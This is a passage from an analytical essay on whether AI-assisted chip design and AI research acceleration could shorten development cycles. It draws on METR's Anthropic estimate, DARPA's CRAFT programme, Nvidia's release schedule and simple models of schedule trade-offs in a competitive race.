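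Loss also doesn't measure much of what makes a model useful. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) says that OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the finished models improved enormously. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, which had about the same loss but scored 149 on a capability index, against 127 for GPT-4o. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, a training stage after pretraining in which models practise tasks such as writing code.

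Anthropic's experience suggests that software can improve quickly without ever-larger training runs. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But training the final model is only part of the computing a developer does, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

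METR also spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic to find out whether AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), reports that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The figure was 1.4 when all developers' models were included. METR guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this.

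The 80% is the most doubtful of these figures. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) points out that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. The likely cause was large-scale reinforcement learning, which Anthropic may simply have adopted a year later. Software progress probably did speed up, by a factor closer to two than seven. None of the proposed explanations involves shorter chip projects.

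### Larger steps and more frequent ones

In the chip technology loop, the industry's habit of making bigger chips on the same schedule doesn't prevent acceleration. What matters in the long run is the yearly rate of improvement, which depends on both the size of each step and the time between steps:

| Improvement per generation | Time between generations | Yearly improvement | Total after six years |
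|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2 years | 41% | 8 times |
| 3 times | 2 years | 73% | 27 times |
| 2 times | 1 year | 100% | 64 times |
| 4 times | 2 years | 100% | 64 times |

If a company doubles chip performance every 24 months, it could use AI either to triple performance in each generation or to keep doubling it but release a generation about every 15 months. Both give the same long-run growth. Progress can also accelerate on a fixed schedule. If each generation takes two years and three successive generations are 2, 3 and 4.5 times as good as their predecessors, yearly improvement rises from 41% to 73% and then to 112%.

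The long cycle does delay the first benefit. Suppose two companies get the same AI tools today. One releases a chip twice as good after 15 months, and the other releases one three times as good after 24 months. Both improve at the same long-run rate, but for nine months only the first has a new chip to sell. If a software takeoff happened during those nine months, the second company's chip would arrive too late to contribute.

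A long cycle also limits how often the feedback loop between chips and AI can repeat. Each time, a new chip has to run better AI, and that AI has to help design another chip. If this takes 30 months, the loop repeats four times in ten years. A software loop with a three-month delay could repeat 40 times. Releasing chips more often doesn't help much if the projects overlap. Meta plans a new chip about every six months, but engineers will have settled much of each design before the previous chip is in service, so AI running on the previous chip can't contribute to the new design from the start.

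Better chips have also been a fairly small part of recent AI progress. Davidson and colleagues use estimates by the research group Epoch AI that the computing power used for training has grown 4.2-fold a year, while better algorithms have added the equivalent of another threefold. Multiplied together, that is 12.6-fold a year. The 4.2-fold growth includes larger budgets and more chips as well as better ones. If better chips contributed 41% a year to it, they accounted for this share of the total, measured in logarithms:

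**ln 1.41 ÷ ln 12.6 ≈ 14%**

At 12.6-fold a year, a 1,000-fold increase takes 33 months. If chips improved by 73% a year instead of 41%, it would take 30 months. If they improved by 100% a year, it would take 29 months, only about four months less than at 41%.

Chip design would matter more if budgets stopped growing. If better chips were the only source of extra computing power, and algorithms still added threefold a year, a combined 1,000-fold increase would take 57 months with chips improving at 41% a year and 46 months at 100%. That saves 11 months, not counting the delay before new chips enter service.

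### Will AI developers run larger experiments instead?

Chip companies used better tools mainly to design larger chips. AI developers could likewise use their researchers' extra productivity to run larger experiments rather than to finish models sooner.

There are some signs of this. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power, because each researcher can now make use of more of it. His model is the one with an elasticity of 1:

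**progress = labour^0.55 × computing^0.45**

If AI doubles the effective labour and Anthropic doubles its research computing in response, progress doubles. Without the extra computing, progress would rise by only 46%. On this view, AI accounts for 55% of the combined effect, which reduces METR's 80% to 44%. The calculation assumes that Anthropic could get the extra computing without steeply rising prices, which is doubtful when chips are scarce.

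This is a rebound effect, but it differs from the one in chip design, where a larger chip uses the engineering time that could have gone into finishing early. In Tadepalli's model, the additional experiments make progress faster.

Research on the models themselves offers a closer parallel. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with different combinations of methods and public data from 2019 to 2025. Over those six years, better data cut the computing needed for a given result 12-fold, while better model designs cut it only 3.7-fold. Patel and Han argue that the main purpose of model research was instead to make much larger training runs possible without the software failing or running out of memory. Chip design tools similarly let engineers use more transistors. However, the experiments used at most 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times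 fewer than are used to train a leading model, so the proportions may be quite different at full scale.

The analogy is strongest for pretraining. A developer commits a large amount of computing power for months and can't easily change the design halfway through, much as a chip company can't after tape-out. If the commenter's account of OpenAI is right, two years of research reached users in one large step, as happens with a new generation of chips.

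The comparison with chip design is weaker for improvements made after pretraining. A developer can improve a finished model with more reinforcement learning or better tools and release it without needing a factory or masks, or waiting for wafers. Davidson and colleagues think that researchers could implement and test some of these improvements in a day. If a release has a fault, the developer can often correct it with an update, whereas a chip company may need a respin. The developer can also release a partly improved model now and a better one next month, so it gives up much less by releasing early than a chip company does.

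METR's estimate doesn't show whether Anthropic used its gains to release models more often or to make larger improvements at the usual interval. Either could make capability grow twice as fast, and either would count as a faster takeoff. The choice matters here because a company that uses its gains to run larger experiments will run short of computing power sooner, and its software progress will then depend more on better chips.

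## Would a race between AI developers push design productivity toward speed?

Chip companies have mostly used higher productivity to make bigger chips, but AI developers racing one another might prefer smaller chips sooner. The argument has four premises:

1. Rivalry raises the cost of delay.
2. Companies respond by accepting smaller or less refined chips.
3. Better design tools let them finish sooner.
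4. The remaining steps, such as manufacturing, don't cancel the gain.

In the model of size and time, with a return to size of 0.5, the best working time was 50 weeks when each week of delay cost 1% of the chip's value. If rivalry doubles that loss to 2%, the best working time halves:

**0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25 weeks**

The team then designs half as much logic, and by Pollack's rule the chip's performance falls by about 29%. Because the 26 weeks of serial time don't shrink, the project shortens by only a third, from 76 weeks to 51. The incentive is also modest. If a chip loses 2% of its value for each week of delay, the smaller chip is worth about 17% more to the company than the larger, later one.

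In this version of the model, rivalry sets the schedule, so better tools don't shorten it any further. Instead, they reduce how much performance the company gives up to meet it. If productivity doubles as well, the company still takes 25 weeks but can build its original design.

Tools do help to shorten the project under Claasen's law, where larger designs bring less and less benefit. The table uses the same starting point as before:

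| Loss per week | Productivity | Best working time | Size of design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Original | 50 weeks | Original |
| 1% | 2 times | 40 weeks | 1.6 times |
| 2% | Original | 32 weeks | 0.64 times |
| 2% | 2 times | 25 weeks | Original |

### When a race rewards the best chip

A race can also make quality more valuable, which pulls in the opposite direction. Suppose a chip's value depends on how it compares with rival chips:

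**value = (performance ÷ rivals' performance)ᵏ**

A higher k means fiercer competition, because a small lead wins more sales. If rivals improve by 1% a week, the return to size is 0.5k and the loss from delay is k% a week. The best working time is then:

**0.5k ÷ 0.01k = 50 weeks**

Fiercer competition of this kind makes both late chips and slow chips worth less, but k cancels out, so the schedule doesn't change.

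The schedule gets shorter if rivals improve faster or if arriving early has value in itself. Faster improvement by rivals probably can't explain a loss of 2% a week, because their chips would have to become 2.8 times as fast every year. Chips that double in speed every two years improve by only 0.7% a week.

A developer waiting for its own chip can usually buy someone else's in the meantime, which also limits how much it loses from a delay. Suppose it gets a fixed number of wafers each week for a year, and its new chip produces twice as much computing power per wafer as the old one. If the new chip is a week late, the developer uses that week's wafers for old chips and loses about 1% of the year's new computing power. Even with no old chip to make instead, it would lose only one week's output in 52, or 1.9%. The loss would exceed 2% a week only if the developer valued early computing power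 more than later computing power.

For a race between AI developers to speed up chip design, the company that designs the chip must also have a reason to hurry. Nvidia sells to most of the competing developers, and a supplier that can sell everything its factories produce loses little by launching a month late. A delay more directly affects developers that design their own chips, as OpenAI did with Jalapeño.

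So far, competition hasn't made leading AI chips small. SemiAnalysis' *The EDA Primer* describes AMD's MI455X, which has 320 billion transistors on 12 pieces of logic silicon. AMD is trying to take customers from Nvidia and has evidently decided that a smaller chip wouldn't win them. This is evidence against the idea that rivals will settle for smaller chips, at least in the present market.

### The late-1990s acceleration

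Competition sped up the move to new manufacturing processes in the 1990s. The 1997 National Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors reports that leading companies were moving from a new process generation every three years to one every two. Products at 250 nm were shipping in 1997, a year ahead of the 1994 forecast, and the roadmap moved the 180 nm generation forward from 2001 to 1999. Leading companies treated the published dates as targets to beat, so the roadmap predicted that many of its figures would be out of date within two or three years.

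Part of the planned acceleration came from taking smaller steps. The roadmap inserted a 150 nm generation and allowed six years to get from 250 nm to 130 nm, a reduction of about 10% a year, which is slightly slower than the traditional 30% every three years. Companies beat that schedule, making the same reduction in four years, from 1998 to 2002, or about 15% a year, by the industry's later, stricter definition of production.

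In a National Research Council symposium report, Kenneth Flamm attributes the two-year cycle partly to competition and partly to what the technology allowed. Randall Isaac of IBM explains in the same report that the move to printing with deep ultraviolet light was easier than the industry had expected. Several other improvements in printing arrived at the same time. Isaac doubted that the faster pace would last, and the 1997 roadmap returned to a three-year cycle from 100 nm onwards.

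This is a precedent for a race shortening a technical cycle, but the cycle was the development of manufacturing processes. Chip design projects didn't get shorter with it. In 2001, when new processes were arriving every two years, the industry's planners still set a 12-month design cycle, and they kept it there until at least 2004. Faster process development may even have encouraged larger designs, since it gave engineers more transistors sooner.

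### What DARPA's programme achieved

DARPA funded faster chip design directly through Circuit Realization at Faster Timescales (CRAFT), a programme to cut design times from years to months. It announced the programme in August 2015, with about $30 million for just over three years (DARPA, 2015). A later DARPA presentation dates the start of work to April 2016. DARPA's *CRAFT* explains that a custom chip could cost up to $100 million and take a large team more than two years. Military engineers therefore often used general-purpose chips, which drew more power than a small aircraft or a soldier's battery could easily supply.

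CRAFT was meant to save time without lowering performance at a given power. Kahng and colleagues described only a hypothetical way to get from 130 weeks to 30, but several teams produced chips that can be compared with it.

At Nvidia, 5 to 10 researchers took an AI test chip from specification to tape-out in six months. They described circuits in C++, generated the RTL with high-level synthesis, and ran the layout tools every day to catch problems early. *High-Productivity IC Design for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Khailany, 2019) estimates that these methods cut the effort of writing and verifying RTL about tenfold. The finished system combined 36 copies of the chip in one package, so the team got a lot of computing power from a small design.

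A university team took nine months to make Celerity, a chip with 511 processor cores. One member describes the team as "junior graduate students" in UC San Diego's *Students Complete 'Arguably Most Complex Chip Ever Created in Academia'*. *The Celerity Open-Source 511-Core RISC-V Tiered Accelerator Fabric* attributes the short schedule to open-source processor cores, an array of repeated small cores, and high-level synthesis for the AI circuits. Celerity grew out of a project with an eventual target of 16 weeks, compared with about 160 for a custom military chip, according to I-Connect007's *Accelerating Design Times for High-Performance Systems-on-Chip*. The researchers aimed for a fivefold reduction on their first attempt, which would be 32 weeks. Nine months is about 39 weeks, a fourfold reduction.

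A team led by the University of California, Berkeley, used its gains differently. It wrote generators, programs that produce a circuit to fit chosen parameters, so engineers could change a design without starting again. Alon (2018), in *Agile Hardware Design with a Generator-Based Methodology*, compares two of the team's chips:

| | First chip | Later chip |
|---|---|---|
| Gates | 10.3 million | 24.6 million |
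| Clock rate of the processor cores | Original | About 3 times |
| Engineering effort | Original | About half |

Gates per unit of effort rose about 4.8-fold. On the logarithmic measure, 56% of that gain went into a larger design and 44% into less work:

**ln 2.4 ÷ ln 4.8 ≈ 56%**

More than half of this team's gain therefore went into chip size, even though the programme was named after faster timescales. Less effort doesn't necessarily mean a shorter schedule, because a smaller team could have taken just as long. The generators saved the most effort when little had to change. Moving the first chip to another factory's process took a fifth of the effort, and the team could go from a changed parameter to a new, verified design in about a week if generators had produced the whole chip.

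CRAFT therefore supports the premise that better tools can shorten a project when a customer asks for speed. The evidence covers only small research chips. Berkeley's larger chip has about 1% as many gates as Meta's MTIA 2i, and none of the teams had to support paying customers. The teams also did not compare their chips with conventional designs for the same job, so it is unclear whether they met DARPA's condition on performance. DARPA lists the programme as complete but gives no overall result.

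Khailany also says a commercial company could use a tenfold cut in effort either to overlap architecture with detailed design and reach the market sooner, or to put more features into each chip. Chip companies have had the same choice since the 1990s.

### Annual releases and overlapping teams

Nvidia's release schedule looks like a better example of a race. Its AI architectures came out in 2020, 2022 and 2024. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, then announced a "one-year rhythm", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA will now release new GPU architecture every year*. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Accelerates GPU, CPU, & AI Platform Roadmap* reports that the new pace also covers processors and networking chips, and that Nvidia would spend much more of its revenue on research and development.

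A company can double its release rate without shortening any project, by running twice as many at once:

**projects under way = length of a project ÷ time between releases**

Khailany puts the typical time from research to product at three to five years. If projects take that long, Nvidia would have an average of 1.5 to 2.5 generations in progress with a release every two years, and three to five with a release every year. The extra spending fits this explanation, since more simultaneous projects need more engineers. But Khailany's figure dates from 2019, and Nvidia may have shortened its projects since then.

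The pace has also been slower than the announcement suggested. TweakTown expected the next architecture, Rubin, in 2025, but Rubin systems began reaching customers only in August 2026. In between, Nvidia sold the GB300, which uses an improved version of the 2024 architecture. This resembles its older practice. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Roadmap Hints At An Annual GPU Architecture Release Cadence*, Nvidia used to release new graphics chips every year, though not always with a new architecture, before it settled into a two-year schedule for about a decade. The Next Platform warned that an annual schedule would be hard to keep without delays.

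Annual chip designs predate the current AI race. Google taped out three TPU designs at 13-month intervals between August 2020 and October 2022, before ChatGPT launched.

More frequent releases still help a company that wants to act on a new idea. An idea that arrives after engineers have fixed the plan for one chip has to wait for the next project to start. That wait averages 12 months if projects start every two years and six months if they start every year. If each project takes three years, doubling the release rate shortens the average time from idea to product by only an eighth, from 48 months to 42.

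### What rivalry can't speed up quickly

Verification limits how much time faster design work can save. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia says AI cuts 10-month, eight-engineer GPU design task to overnight job* describes a large gain on one task, but Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, called design verification the "really long pole" and said the company was looking for ways to use AI to prove more quickly that designs work.

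A company in a hurry could verify less and take a greater risk of a respin. Suppose it saves ten weeks this way, but the chance of needing a 26-week respin rises from 50% to 80%. The expected saving is:

**10 − 0.30 × 26 ≈ 2 weeks**

If the chance rose to 90%, the company would expect to finish slightly later than if it had been patient. These numbers are invented, but respins are common. SemiAnalysis reports that the first version of an advanced chip rarely goes into production.

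Rivalry makes companies more willing to spend money to save time. If a company expects a chip to earn $10 billion and loses 1% of that for each week of delay, a week's delay costs it $100 million, so it would pay tens of millions for an extra set of masks to finish a week earlier. It could tape out an early version as an experiment and correct the design while the factory makes the first chips. But each attempt still takes months to manufacture, however much the company pays.

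Supply is harder to speed up because new factories take years to build. In the short run, a developer that pays more for wafers or memory mostly takes them from other buyers. Wccftech's *Is NVIDIA Leading Itself Into an AI Supply Chain Exhaustion* cites the analyst Dan Nystedt's view that Nvidia's annual releases might exhaust its suppliers. Wccftech has also forecast that Rubin systems will use more low-power memory in 2027 than Apple and Samsung combined. If these predictions are right, finishing a design earlier would improve the chips the factories produce but not increase their number. The Next Platform considers the volume Nvidia ships more important than how often it releases a new chip.

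Scarce wafers also give developers a reason to keep refining a design. When a company can't get more wafers, a chip that does 10% more work per wafer is the only way to get 10% more computing power from its allocation.

### A race to a takeoff

The precedents all come from markets where a company that lost one round could compete in the next. A race to be first to an AI takeoff could be different, because if the winner gained a lasting advantage, a chip that arrived afterwards might be worth almost nothing to the losers. No industry has competed under such conditions, so the effect on chip schedules is conjecture.

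The model can at least show what the conjecture implies. Suppose there is a fixed chance each week that someone wins the race, after which a new chip has no value. This chance adds to the 1% a week that a company already loses because rival chips improve:

| Weekly chance that the race ends | Best working time | Total with 26 weeks of serial time | Performance | Chance that the chip arrives in time |
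|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50 weeks | 76 weeks | Original | 100% |
| 1% | 25 weeks | 51 weeks | 29% lower | 60% |
| 4% | 10 weeks | 36 weeks | 55% lower | 24% |

If the race has a 1% chance of ending each week, developers expect it to last about 100 weeks. A shorter project then makes sense, because it raises the chance of the chip arriving in time from 47% on the 76-week schedule to 60%. If the weekly chance is 4%, they expect the race to last about 25 weeks. The company should then hurry even more, but its chip would be much worse and would probably still arrive too late. The real odds of arriving in time would be even lower, since Jalapeño needs about a year from tape-out to the start of deployment.

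A developer that expected such a short race would do better to buy existing chips and assign its engineers to software. Designing chips quickly would therefore be most useful in a race lasting several years, long enough for a new chip to enter service and affect the outcome.
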